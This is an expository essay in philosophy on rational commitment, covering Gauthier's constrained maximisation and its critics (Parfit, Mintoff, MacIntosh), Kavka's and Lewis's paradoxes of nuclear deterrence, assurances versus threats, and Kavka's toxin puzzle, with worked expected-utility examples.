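$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

The left side measures how well constrained maximisers can tell each other from exploiters. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the danger of meeting an exploiter, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

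With *u''* = 2/3, *u'* = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the right side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *p* falls to 0.6 and *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser can expect only about 0.38, while the straightforward one can expect about 0.43. Being able to read others better than chance is therefore not enough. The threshold also depends heavily on how many constrained people there are:

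| Share of people who are constrained | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Half | 3 |
| A quarter | 5 |
| A tenth | 11 |

Smaller gains from cooperation also raise the threshold. If *u''* were 1/2 instead of 2/3, the threshold would double to 6 in a population where half the people were constrained. So Gauthier has not shown that constraint is the best disposition for everyone everywhere, because the few people who try it in a population of cheats will probably lose by it.

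The formula also assumes that everyone is equally easy to read. In the example with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a skilled liar who can fool constrained maximisers more than 30% of the time does better by remaining a straightforward maximiser. Parfit argues more generally that the most useful disposition would be to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and that some people can surely manage this. Gauthier later stopped claiming that we cannot deceive others, and argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely probably outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have safely broken. Parfit asks what those benefits are for someone who can get away with insincerity. Sincerity might give her a clearer conscience, but he doubts that this is enough for Gauthier's purposes.

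### Two conditional cooperators

The argument about transparent people has another gap, which Mintoff discusses at length. When two constrained maximisers meet, each knows that the other will cooperate if and only if the other expects cooperation in return. It does not follow that either will cooperate, because their expectations would prove correct whether both expected cooperation or both expected none.

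One remedy is to define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser. Two constrained maximisers would then cooperate, but the definition is circular, and nobody has an independent idea of what such a person is. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested relying on a separate trait, the readiness to return cooperation if the other person has already cooperated. Mintoff's counterexample is a person who is trustworthy but does not trust others. She would never cheat someone who had cooperated first, but when both must choose at the same time, she refuses to cooperate because she fears that the other will cheat. Under Campbell's definition, constrained maximisers would have to cooperate with her even when they knew that she would not cooperate with them, which Gauthier never intended.

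Mintoff also objects that Gauthier has each person choose a disposition as though everyone else's were fixed, when the dilemma arises because people respond to one another. Gauthier says that choosing a disposition is only a device for asking which one is best to have. Mintoff thinks the problem remains, because a disposition's value also depends on which ones others have. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) reaches a similar conclusion after adding accidental exploitation to the model. He argues that Gauthier's result applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

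These objections weaken the claim that constraint is the best disposition for a whole society of rational people. They have much less force in Parfit's desert case, where the stranger has to act first and the man clearly benefits from being trustworthy. But that benefit does not yet show that paying is rational.

### From the disposition to the act

Gregory Kavka, in a review of *Morals by Agreement* that Mintoff quotes, allowed that constrained maximisers may well get more chances to cooperate. But he denied that their individual acts of constraint are therefore rational. To answer him, Gauthier needs a principle that connects the usefulness of a disposition to the rationality of acting on it. Parfit considers three that Gauthier held or might turn to. They can be called foresight, hindsight and present benefit:

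- Foresight: it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that this would make one's life go better.
- Hindsight: it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
- Present benefit: it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is now making one's life go better.

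The table shows when each principle supports acting on the disposition. In the fatal threat case, that means refusing to hand over the coconut.

| | Foresight | Hindsight | Present benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal threat, and the disposition has proved a mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Fatal threat, but the disposition once saved his life | Yes | Yes | No |
| The drugged father burns his manuscripts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
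| A trustworthy person could secretly break a promise | Yes | Yes | No |

Gauthier first judged dispositions by foresight, which implies that the threat-ignorer should let the woman blow him up, since he had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted this and wrote, "We are unmoved." He later moved to hindsight, saying that nobody need stick to a disposition that they know has failed to make their life go better. The change weakens his moral theory only slightly, because most people who become trustworthy gain by it over their lives as a whole.

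Parfit answers with a version of the case in which the man would have died earlier if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Suppose he would have died five years ago, and that he will live another thirty years if he gives up the coconut now. The disposition has given him five extra years, so hindsight supports acting on it, even though he will lose thirty years by refusing. A person who has gained from being trustworthy may feel that she owes it to others to keep her word, but Parfit sees no comparable reason to remain a threat-ignorer.

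Parfit adds that even Gauthier should want the man to try to lose the disposition. People who dropped their dispositions whenever these became disastrous would be better off, so on Gauthier's own view it would be rational to drop them. As stated, this argument doesn't work for transparent people, because the woman on the island would have seen such an exception and exploited it. But Parfit needs only a narrower tendency, such as dropping the disposition once rescuers have landed, which would give her little to exploit before they arrived.

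Present benefit avoids these verdicts, because being a threat-ignorer does the man no good once she has made the threat. But it also removes much of Gauthier's argument for keeping promises. In the desert, the man benefits from being trustworthy while the stranger is deciding whether to help him. Once he is home, he has had the ride, and if he could slip indoors and never see the stranger again, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to keep his money. According to Parfit, present benefit then makes it rational to break the promise, since the man would be acting on the disposition that is best for him at that moment.

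It can still be rational to keep some promises, because people are often negotiating a new agreement while they carry out an old one, and so still need to be trustworthy. Gauthier could extend this argument to other promises by claiming that nobody can count on breaking a promise secretly. But Parfit points out that this would just be the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy. Gauthier's theory was meant to cover promises that really do make people worse off when they keep them.

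Saying that a trustworthy person cannot break her promises would not help much either. Someone can seem trustworthy and sincerely intend to pay, and still change her mind when the time comes. Parfit also argues, as he did about the threat-ignorer, that being unable to overcome a disposition does not make acting on it rational.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, gives a different defense of commitments that are disadvantageous to keep. He proposes that a person who would gain by being committed to an act should change what she wants, so that the act serves her preferences by the time she performs it. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), he explains that for promises this means coming to care more about keeping them than about one's original goals. The stranded man would then pay because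 he wanted to keep his word more than he wanted the money.

MacIntosh argues that once the new preference has got the man home, his present preferences give him no reason to drop it. The man adopted it as a means, but he now values keeping promises for its own sake. If he really can change in this way, paying is also rational under causal decision theory. But the act is then rational because it serves what he wants when he acts, so it does not inherit its rationality from the disposition. The proposal would not make the drugged father's acts rational, since he still wants to keep the manuscripts he is burning.

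### Gauthier on the drugged father

All three principles support the father in burning his manuscripts. The drug was worth taking, has already helped him, and is still protecting him. Gauthier accepts this result, writing that taking the drug gives the father the rational disposition for his situation and that "the actions to which it gives rise are rational actions". He means only that being mad is useful until the danger has passed. If the father had to choose one disposition for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold.

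In Parfit's revised story, the crazy acts have only bad effects. On Gauthier's view, they are still rational as long as the harm does not outweigh the benefit of the drug. Gauthier need not say that the father would be rational to kill his children.

Parfit finds the view extreme even with that limit. David Hume thought that reason could not tell people what to want, but even he required a rational person to be trying to achieve her aims. Gauthier's view does not require this. The father could burn the manuscripts because he believes that burning them is irrational, and Gauthier would still have to call the act rational.

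Gauthier admits that the verdict may sound wrong, but replies that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate. Parfit denies this, since he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. Gauthier himself says the case shows that our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken. Giving the word a new meaning would not correct those ideas, and it would make his view trivial.

A defender could limit the view to dispositions that work through a person's own reasoning. That would exclude the father's madness but keep constrained maximisation, in which a person decides after considering how likely others are to cooperate. But it would not exclude the threat-ignorer, who is sane, so the fatal threat case is the more serious problem for Gauthier.

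### Useful beliefs about rationality

Gauthier also argued for his view from the benefits of believing it. An early version of the argument starts from the ordinary self-interest theory. Believing Gauthier's view may let people make agreements that others would otherwise refuse, so under the self-interest theory, people should believe his view instead. Gauthier concluded from this that his view is correct.

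In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan explained why this argument fails whether or not the self-interest theory is true. If the theory is true, Gauthier's view must be false, because it conflicts with the theory on whether people should keep promises when doing so is worse for them. If the theory is false, Gauthier's view might be true, but it is no evidence for his view that a false theory implies people should believe it.

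Gauthier later argued for his view directly, without starting from the self-interest theory. He could still say that it is rational to believe his view because believing it makes people's lives better. Parfit replies that these benefits give people a practical reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true. The dying man who pays to be convinced that he is healthy likewise has only a practical reason for his belief.

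Gauthier himself made much the same point. He imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and said it would then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit adds an example in which the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. People might benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Even without a demon, one person might benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite, and the two beliefs cannot both be true. Parfit concludes that if Gauthier relies only on the benefits of believing his view, he shows at most that the rationality of acting morally is a useful illusion.

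Gauthier also objects that, on the self-interest theory, being rational can make someone worse off, as when nobody trusts a straightforward maximiser. But he concedes that people could also suffer for reasoning well about facts, if someone directly rewarded bad reasoning, and he says that no theory could prevent this. Parfit points out that a theory could prevent it by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning benefits the reasoner. That would plainly be a worse account of good reasoning, so a theory of rational action does not become better just by ensuring that rationality always benefits the agent.

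Gauthier has a better answer to Kagan if he holds that a way of choosing is rational because it is useful. MacIntosh attributes to him the principle that the correct way to deliberate is the one that makes a person's life go best if she follows it. On this reading, Gauthier does not infer that a belief is true from its usefulness. The demon who rewards beliefs is not a counterexample either, because he rewards people for what they believe, regardless of how they deliberate.

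A different demon poses a problem for Gauthier's principle. This demon can predict who will deliberate in a way that later leads them to burn their manuscripts for nothing, and he rewards them in advance for deliberating that way. If the reward is large enough, the principle makes the burning rational, even after the demon has given the reward and left. Someone who thinks the drugged father acts irrationally will probably say the same about this person, who has taken no drug.

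## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

On Parfit's island, the woman's threats were useful to her while they made the man obey. Once he has refused to hand over his coconut, setting off the bomb would gain her nothing and kill them both. But her threats could never have frightened him if he had known she wouldn't carry them out. A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack may be in a similar position, and much of the philosophical work on failed threats is about nuclear deterrence.

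### The paradox of deterrence

Gregory Kavka gave the problem its classic form in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), which he later reprinted and defended in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He describes a nation that believes it can reliably stop a rival from attacking only by threatening nuclear retaliation. Bluffing is too dangerous because the rival would probably find out through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger everyone else on earth. The nation knows it would then have conclusive reasons to hold back. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

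This sounds absurd because people usually judge an intention by the act intended. Someone who sets out to kill a person, and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka thinks this is normally reasonable, since most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects another person, who learns of it and changes his plans, and if it succeeds, the agent never does what she intended.

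Kavka was mainly concerned with morality, but he points out that rationality raises a parallel problem. The two can come apart. A leader who wants revenge and cares nothing for foreigners might serve her own aims by retaliating, however wrong it would be. To keep to rationality, suppose that the agent does not want revenge for its own sake, and that she will have more reason to hold back than to retaliate once the attack has come. Three plausible claims then conflict:

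- It would be irrational to retaliate after an attack.
- It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be irrational to do something, it is irrational to intend to do it.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, stresses that few cases of deterrence are paradoxical. In a paradoxical case, the threat is worth making, only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter the enemy, and retaliating would protect neither the agent's reputation nor anything else she cares about. An agent does not need a sincere intention if she can deter her enemy by bluffing, building a machine that retaliates automatically, making people afraid of her temper, or leaving them guessing. Retaliation can also serve a further end. A court that punishes a thief helps to deter the next one, and Kavka warns that our approval of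 carrying out threats may come from cases of that kind.

Lewis thinks that US nuclear deterrence was never such a case, and that the paradox has only done harm in public debate. Kavka is less sure, though he accepts that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation probably deters present adversaries, whatever anyone intends. A more reckless leader might one day come to power, and a government might not recognise the danger in time to change its policy.

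Some philosophers escape the paradox by denying that anyone may form such an intention. James Sterba, for example, describes a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. You will probably pay, so he will probably never shoot, but he was still wrong to form the intention. Kavka replies that this gunman is not preventing anything terrible. If you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that he was wrong to threaten you. This still doesn't settle what he should do if you refuse.

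### Gauthier's first view

Gauthier originally held that an agent in a paradoxical case should both form the intention and carry it out. He defended this in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Three utilities are enough to put the argument in numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to the agent, an attack that she leaves unanswered *u*, and mutual ruin 0, where *u* lies between 0 and 1. Without the intention to retaliate, she faces an attack with probability *p*. With the intention, she faces one with a lower probability *q*, and she retaliates if it comes. Her expected utilities are

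$$EU(\text{no intention}) = (1-p) + pu$$

$$EU(\text{intention}) = 1-q$$

Forming the intention is therefore better if *q* is less than *p*(1 − *u*). Suppose that *u* is 0.5, *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1. Forming the intention is then worth 0.9, and not forming it is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With these values of *u* and *p*, forming it would be better for any *q* below 0.2. If an unanswered attack were much milder, with *u* at 0.9, *q* would have to be below 0.04, because retaliation would then do much more damage than the attack.

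If the attack comes, retaliating gives the agent 0 and holding back gives her 0.5, so causal decision theory favours holding back. A policy-selection theorist who compares policies from before the attack will favour the one that includes retaliating, because its expected value is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the policy of holding back. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some earlier commitment guarantees that the agent will carry out her threat. The figure of 0.9 depends on that guarantee, which an agent who is free to choose again may be unable to give.

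Gauthier thought rationality itself could supply the guarantee. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning. Forming the intention to retaliate has the best expected result, so it must be rational. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh remarks that this looks like wishful thinking, because the agent would benefit if retaliating were rational, and the argument concludes that it is. Gauthier can reply, as he could to Kagan, that a way of choosing is rational because it is useful.

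He also argued that a rational person assesses long stretches of her conduct together, and so judges an act by the plan it belongs to. Kavka agrees that plans are useful, since they save effort and help people coordinate. But people ordinarily think it rational to revise a plan when the stakes are high and they have learned something relevant. An agent whose threat has just failed is in that position, because she adopted the plan to prevent an attack and can no longer prevent it.

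### Lewis: separate verdicts on separate acts

Lewis and Kavka give up the third of the conflicting claims, that it is irrational to intend an irrational act. Gauthier had objected that anyone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis replies that he approves of forming the intention today but condemns retaliating tomorrow, because these are different acts with different consequences. In the example above, forming the intention raises the agent's prospects from 0.8 to 0.9, and retaliating lowers them from 0.5 to 0. Parfit adds that deterrence requires the intention but not the act. It succeeds if the enemy believes in the intention and stays at home, and once he attacks, nothing the agent does can make it succeed.

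Lewis admits that his reply may seem too quick, because the same person performs both acts. He considers soldiers who, to protect their country, form a sincere intention to retaliate. They were right to form it, but they are now ready to massacre people for nothing. Lewis thinks they are a strange mixture of good and evil, and that only a God who has to send them to heaven or hell needs a single verdict on them. Parfit likewise gives separate verdicts on Kate and on her overwork.

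In a footnote, Lewis raises a better objection to his own view. An agent cannot give herself an intention just by saying "I shall" firmly. An intention seems to consist of beliefs and desires about one's future acts, so to implant the intention to retaliate, she would have to implant a desire that will move her to do it. Retaliating would then be rational after all, because it would satisfy that desire.

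According to Lewis, whether it is rational to carry out the threat depends on how a person's new desire to retaliate fits with their other desires. A leader who wants above all to keep the number of deaths low might hypnotise herself into craving revenge if an enemy attacks. If she retaliates after an attack, she satisfies the craving but defeats most of what she cares about. Lewis would call her retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it does not serve her desires as a whole.

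Kavka thinks that a fully rational agent could not form the intention to retaliate simply by deciding to. She would see that the reasons will be against retaliating, and a disposition to act against her own view of the reasons is not a rational intention. She would have to change herself indirectly, as a lazy but ambitious student might enrol at a good college in the hope of picking up other people's habits. So it can be rational to try to make oneself less rational, as the father in Parfit's example does by taking the drug. Kavka jokes that if Gauthier's theory is wrong but persuasive, an agent who needs to deter someone could make herself suitably irrational by reading Gauthier.

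On Lewis's and Kavka's view, an agent who cannot change herself in this way may be unable to make a threat that would very probably have saved her. Gauthier took this as a sign that Lewis and Kavka had misdescribed rationality. They can reply, as Parfit does about the stranded man, that her misfortune is no objection to their account.

### Assurances and threats

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence. He still thought that a commitment could make it rational to do something that leaves one worse off, but he now saw an important difference between assurances and threats. Two stories about farmers illustrate this difference.

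In the first, which Gauthier adapts from Hume, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but the neighbour will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect, and she is indifferent to what happens to him. She is also a poor liar, so she can get his help only by sincerely assuring him that she will return it. Gauthier calls this an "assurance" rather than a "promise" to leave moral obligations aside.

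In the second story, the two farms share a lane to the public road. The neighbour lives further along, and he and the farmer have always maintained the shared part together. He now proposes to stop, reasoning that she needs the lane anyway and will maintain it without him. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. He would lose more from a ruined lane than he would save by not working on it. But carrying out the threat would hurt her too, because maintaining the lane alone is better for her than having no usable lane.

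The farmer ranks the possible results as follows.

| | Best for her | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | He helps her and she does not help him | They help each other | They harvest alone |
| Lane | They go on sharing the work | She maintains the lane alone | Nobody maintains the lane |

If the neighbour has helped with her harvest, the farmer gets her second-best result by returning his help. She could now do better by breaking her promise, but if she had never made it, she would have harvested alone, which is her worst result. Now suppose that he has ignored her threat and stopped working on the lane. If she carries out the threat, she gets her worst result. If she had never made it, he would have stopped anyway and she would have maintained the lane alone, which is her second-best result.

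Gauthier's new test is whether keeping the commitment will leave a person better off than she would have been had she never made it. The farmer should therefore return her neighbour's help, but she should not carry out her threat to let the lane go to ruin. An assurance leaves her with something burdensome to do if it works, whereas a threat does so only if it fails. So when she is deciding whether to carry out a threat, she already knows that making it did her no good.

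Nuclear retaliation in the earlier example fails the same test. The agent gets 0 if she retaliates, but would have had at least 0.5 if she had never made the threat. Gauthier still holds that a rational person can't sincerely intend to do what she expects to be irrational, so she can't sincerely make a threat if she foresees that carrying it out will be irrational. He admits that this is embarrassing for him, although he is not altogether sorry to find that threats are irrational.

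This new test is close to the hindsight principle, so it has trouble with the same case, in which the threat-ignorer's disposition once saved his life. It can require someone to accept a loss for benefits he would keep anyway.

### When an assurance turns out badly

Gauthier finds that the test also rules out some assurances people would want to give. He changes the harvest story so that the farmer cannot be sure exchanging help will benefit her. If each harvests alone, she gets 5 and her neighbour gets 9. If they help each other, he gets 10, and she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. She learns which after he has helped her but before she has to help him. If she then refuses, she gets 10 and he gets 0.

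If she gives the assurance and keeps it whatever happens, she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than the 5 she would get alone. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word will leave her with 0, and she would have had 5 without giving it. By Gauthier's test, it would then be irrational to help. She can foresee this, so the most she can sincerely offer is to help if she is lucky. That offer is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her neighbour. He prefers the 9 he gets by harvesting alone, so she is left with 5.

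The farmer could get her 6.4 if it were rational to keep any commitment that was reasonable to make given what she knew at the time. Gauthier once held this view, and notes that it would also have her carry out failed threats. He now rejects it because the farmer gave her assurance believing it was the best course open to her, and if she is unlucky, she learns that this belief was mistaken. Keeping the commitment anyway would ignore what she has learned. In the original harvest story, she learns nothing of the kind, because her neighbour helps her, as she hoped.

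A defender of the earlier view can reply that the agent has learned much less than this suggests. She always knew there was a 20% chance of bad luck, and she accepted it because the bargain was worth making. MacIntosh makes a similar point about threats. Someone who refuses to make any threat that might end in ruin avoids an unlikely disaster but may expose herself to a far more likely one. If an attack is almost certain without the threat and very unlikely with it, making the threat seems the better choice.

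MacIntosh also doubts that assurances and threats differ as much as Gauthier needs them to. A farmer who returns her neighbour's help passes up something better too, since she could go to Florida after receiving his help. She is still better off than she would have been without the assurance, a consolation that a person who carries out a failed threat lacks. But if it is hard to see how a rational person could knowingly choose the worse result, it is hard in both cases. Lewis and Kavka avoid this difficulty because they would call both acts irrational.

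### Threats made under a general policy

So far, Gauthier has considered each commitment by itself. He relaxes his position by letting people adopt policies of giving assurances or making threats whenever certain circumstances arise. A firm, for example, may have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts its prices. In a particular case, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But the firm may still be better off, after paying that cost, than if it had never adopted the policy. If so, Gauthier concludes, retaliating is rational.

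Suppose the farmer in the risky harvest makes ten such bargains, with ten neighbours who never hear about one another. Compared with harvesting alone, she gains 3 each time she is lucky and loses 5 each time she is not. If she is lucky eight times and keeps her word every time, she finishes 8 × 3 − 2 × 5 = 14 ahead. Someone who makes ten threats and has to carry out two of them might finish ahead in the same way.

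This helps Gauthier with the cases that his test had wrongly excluded, but it does not answer Lewis. In each unlucky case, the farmer gets 10 if she breaks her word and 0 if she keeps it, and the example stipulates that breaking it will not affect her dealings with anyone else. She keeps the gains from her other bargains either way. Anyone who thinks that Parfit's threat-ignorer should not die for the sake of years he has already had will probably also think that the farmer should not give up the 10 because she was lucky in other bargains.

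Gauthier argues that even a policy of making threats can't rationally include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it if she had to carry it out. She might calculate that the threat is so unlikely to fail that making it has the best expected result. But if it did fail, the disaster would outweigh everything she had gained, or could hope to gain, from all her other threats. She would then do better not to carry it out, and because she can see this beforehand, she can't sincerely make the threat if she is rational.

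Gauthier therefore treats policies differently from a policy-selection theorist. An updateless agent does not rank her policies again after a threat has failed. In the nuclear example, she keeps to her policy because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Gauthier has the agent ask again when the time comes to act whether she is better off with her policy than with none. An agent who has just suffered a nuclear attack will reach a different answer than she did the day before.

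He accepts that his view sometimes makes rationality a handicap, which was his complaint about other theories. Someone might need to make an apocalyptic threat to save herself from a terrible misfortune and be unable to do so because she is rational. His earlier view would allow the threat, but it would also have her carry it out when she could see that doing so was leading her to disaster. He concludes that no account of reasons can ensure that a person who acts on them will expect to do best from every point in time.

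Gauthier also suggests that fully rational people may not threaten one another, since the rational response to someone who might make threats may be a policy of resisting them.

### MacIntosh: coming to want retaliation

MacIntosh thinks that both of Gauthier's theories fail, however terrible the retaliation would be, because the best disposition changes once an attack has happened. Before the attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but after the attack and before the agent has responded, it is best to be disposed to hold back. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition is best, she should now adopt the second disposition and hold back. Her enemy can work this out too, so the original disposition will not deter him. MacIntosh credits Mark Vorobej with this objection to Gauthier's account of deterrence, and had himself made a parallel objection about cooperation.

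Gauthier answers that the agent allowed for the chance of failure when she chose her disposition, so she would be counting it twice if she reopened the question. MacIntosh replies that she now faces a different choice. Before the attack, the disposition to retaliate might have prevented all harm, but now it can only add to the harm. The same problem arises with assurances. Once her neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do best to adopt an intention not to help him in return.

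She could avoid the difficulty by making her disposition impossible to remove. In his later paper, MacIntosh imagines a leader locked into an exoskeleton that will force her finger onto the button if an enemy attacks. Putting it on may be rational. But the machine would then be retaliating rather than the leader, so the case doesn't show whether choosing to retaliate is rational. If Gauthier's dispositions worked like the exoskeleton, they would ensure the behaviour without making it a rational act.

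MacIntosh's own solution, as with promises, is for the agent to change what she wants. A leader who wants to minimize harm can see that the best way to do so is to become someone who wants to retaliate. So she comes to prefer minimizing harm unless an enemy attacks despite her threat, in which case she wants most of all to retaliate. Her enemy sees the change and is afraid to attack. If he attacks anyway, retaliating serves her new preferences, which give her no reason to change back.

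In the nuclear example, changing her preferences is worthwhile because it raises her prospects from 0.8 to 0.9, measured by her original utilities. Afterwards, she no longer prefers an unanswered attack to mutual ruin. She therefore chooses the act with the best expected result at each stage, although she judges results by different preferences before and after the change.

MacIntosh also answers Lewis's footnote. Adding a craving for revenge to a set of humane desires would indeed leave the agent in conflict with herself, so he proposes that she revise the whole set to rank retaliation above all else after an attack. Retaliating would then serve her desires taken together, and Lewis would have no grounds for calling it rational only in a minimal sense. But the case would no longer be paradoxical by Lewis's own conditions, because retaliation would serve one of her ends.

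Someone can satisfy a preference by giving it up. MacIntosh describes a man who will receive something he badly wants only if he comes to want not to have it. If his preference changes and he receives it, he won't enjoy it, but he will have satisfied his original preference. People often want things they will never enjoy, as when they make a will to provide for their families. Likewise, the leader who stops wanting always to minimise harm makes it more likely that no harm will occur.

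MacIntosh claims that Gauthier's later theory contradicts itself if it doesn't permit a change like this. Suppose the leader could have someone brainwash her into intending to retaliate. Gauthier's theory implies that she should, since her life will probably go better if she does. But it also implies that the resulting intention would be irrational, and MacIntosh takes this to mean that she should not cause herself to have it. This last step is doubtful, because Parfit's father has good reason to take a drug that will make him act irrationally, and there is no contradiction in saying so. Gauthier's theory contradicts itself only if it forbids people to cause irrational states in themselves, and Lewis, Kavka and Parfit all deny that a theory of rationality must forbid this.

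MacIntosh's most ambitious claim is that a fully rational person would not need a hypnotist to change her desires. They would change by themselves when changing them would help to satisfy them, just as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, while the usefulness of wanting revenge does not show that revenge is worth having. He could answer that, on a Humean view, desires are neither correct nor incorrect, so we can assess only their usefulness. Even so, people rarely lose a desire just by seeing that they would be better off without it, which is why Schelling's smokers needed tricks. MacIntosh would say that they are irrational to that extent, which is a demanding standard.

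Another objection is that the new preference is mad. MacIntosh replies that he is asking only whether acquiring it would serve the agent's original aims. His proposal does not justify retaliation by someone who has merely resolved to retaliate and still wants, above all, to minimize harm. He agrees with Lewis and Kavka that it would be irrational for her to retaliate.

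## The toxin puzzle: binding oneself by intention alone

A leader who has only resolved to retaliate has nothing but her intention to hold her to the plan. Nuclear deterrence is a poor case for studying how well an intention can bind someone, because so many lives are at stake and the moment for acting may never come. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case without these complications.

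An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, she will receive the money hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she can then change her mind and still keep the money.

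The toxin itself does not deter her, since she would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. At first she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it once the money arrives. But if at midnight she plans to change her mind later, she does not intend to drink the toxin; at most, she intends to form that intention. She may then think that she will really have to drink it. But drinking it in the afternoon cannot affect whether the billionaire paid her that morning, and she already knows that she will realize this when the time comes.

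By then she can also check her balance, so the case resembles Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Kavka adds that she has no evidence that drinking correlates with winning, because either she is the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers.

### What the contract rules out

The billionaire's contract rules out outside incentives to drink. The woman may not, for example, promise someone who would never release her that she will drink, sign a contract giving all her money to the political party she likes least unless she drinks, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would make drinking her best act even under the causal rule, and there would be no puzzle.

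She may not hire a hypnotist either, because an implanted intention would not show that she can form the intention by deciding to. She also may not forget the main facts of her situation. If she forgot that the payment does not depend on drinking, she would intend to drink only because of a mistake. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes a subtler trick that breaks the same rule. The agent arranges for the toxin to be in her tea tomorrow, confident that by then she will have forgotten about it. She can now intend to drink it unknowingly with her tea, although she is sure she will have no reason to drink it.

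Kavka says that a promise to herself could help if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, but he stipulates that she does not. The blog post *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) is more hopeful about such inner devices, which the psychologist George Ainslie called private side bets. She might stake her confidence in all her future resolutions on drinking the toxin. If she would really lose that confidence by refusing, and keeping it matters more to her than avoiding a day's illness, she has a reason to drink. To exclude such cases, Mele has the billionaire require her to be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink.

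She might also try making herself irrational, like the father in the robber case. Mele doubts that this would help, because irrational people still have reasons for what they do on purpose, and nothing suggests that they tend to drink toxins by accident. The father's drug only had to stop him from responding to threats, whereas her irrationality would have to make her do one particular thing at a particular time.

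### Why she cannot simply intend to drink

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument in steps, which can be put as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, she will either have the money or not, whatever she does then.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it will make her ill.
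4. She knows all this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So she cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin, and she cannot win the money.

The fifth step rests on Kavka's view that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act, such as its good consequences. The million is a reason to have the intention, but it is not a reason to drink. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, she would only have to give the command at midnight. Kavka imagines her gritting her teeth and muttering over and over that she will drink the toxin, which seems unlikely to work. He compares intending with believing. Someone who offers you money to believe that it is raining gives you no evidence of rain, and you can't form the belief just because you would like the money.

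The claim that a person cannot intend to drink the toxin may mean two things. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes conditions that an attitude must meet to be an intention at all from conditions that a person must meet to form one rationally. A person who fails only the second kind might still acquire the intention by a non-rational process such as hypnosis. Kavka's definition suggests the first kind, but the ban on hypnotists suggests the second, since the ban would be unnecessary if hypnosis could not produce the intention.

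Mele tests the definition with a character called Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin that comes near him, by deceiving him or by getting him to drink in his sleep. The genius does not care whether Ted drinks on purpose. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he may as well intend to. He plans to stir it into a milkshake at 12:01 the next day. He still has no reason to drink the toxin, on purpose or otherwise, but he has a reason to form the intention, because having it at midnight will earn him a million dollars. Mele concludes that Ted wins the money.

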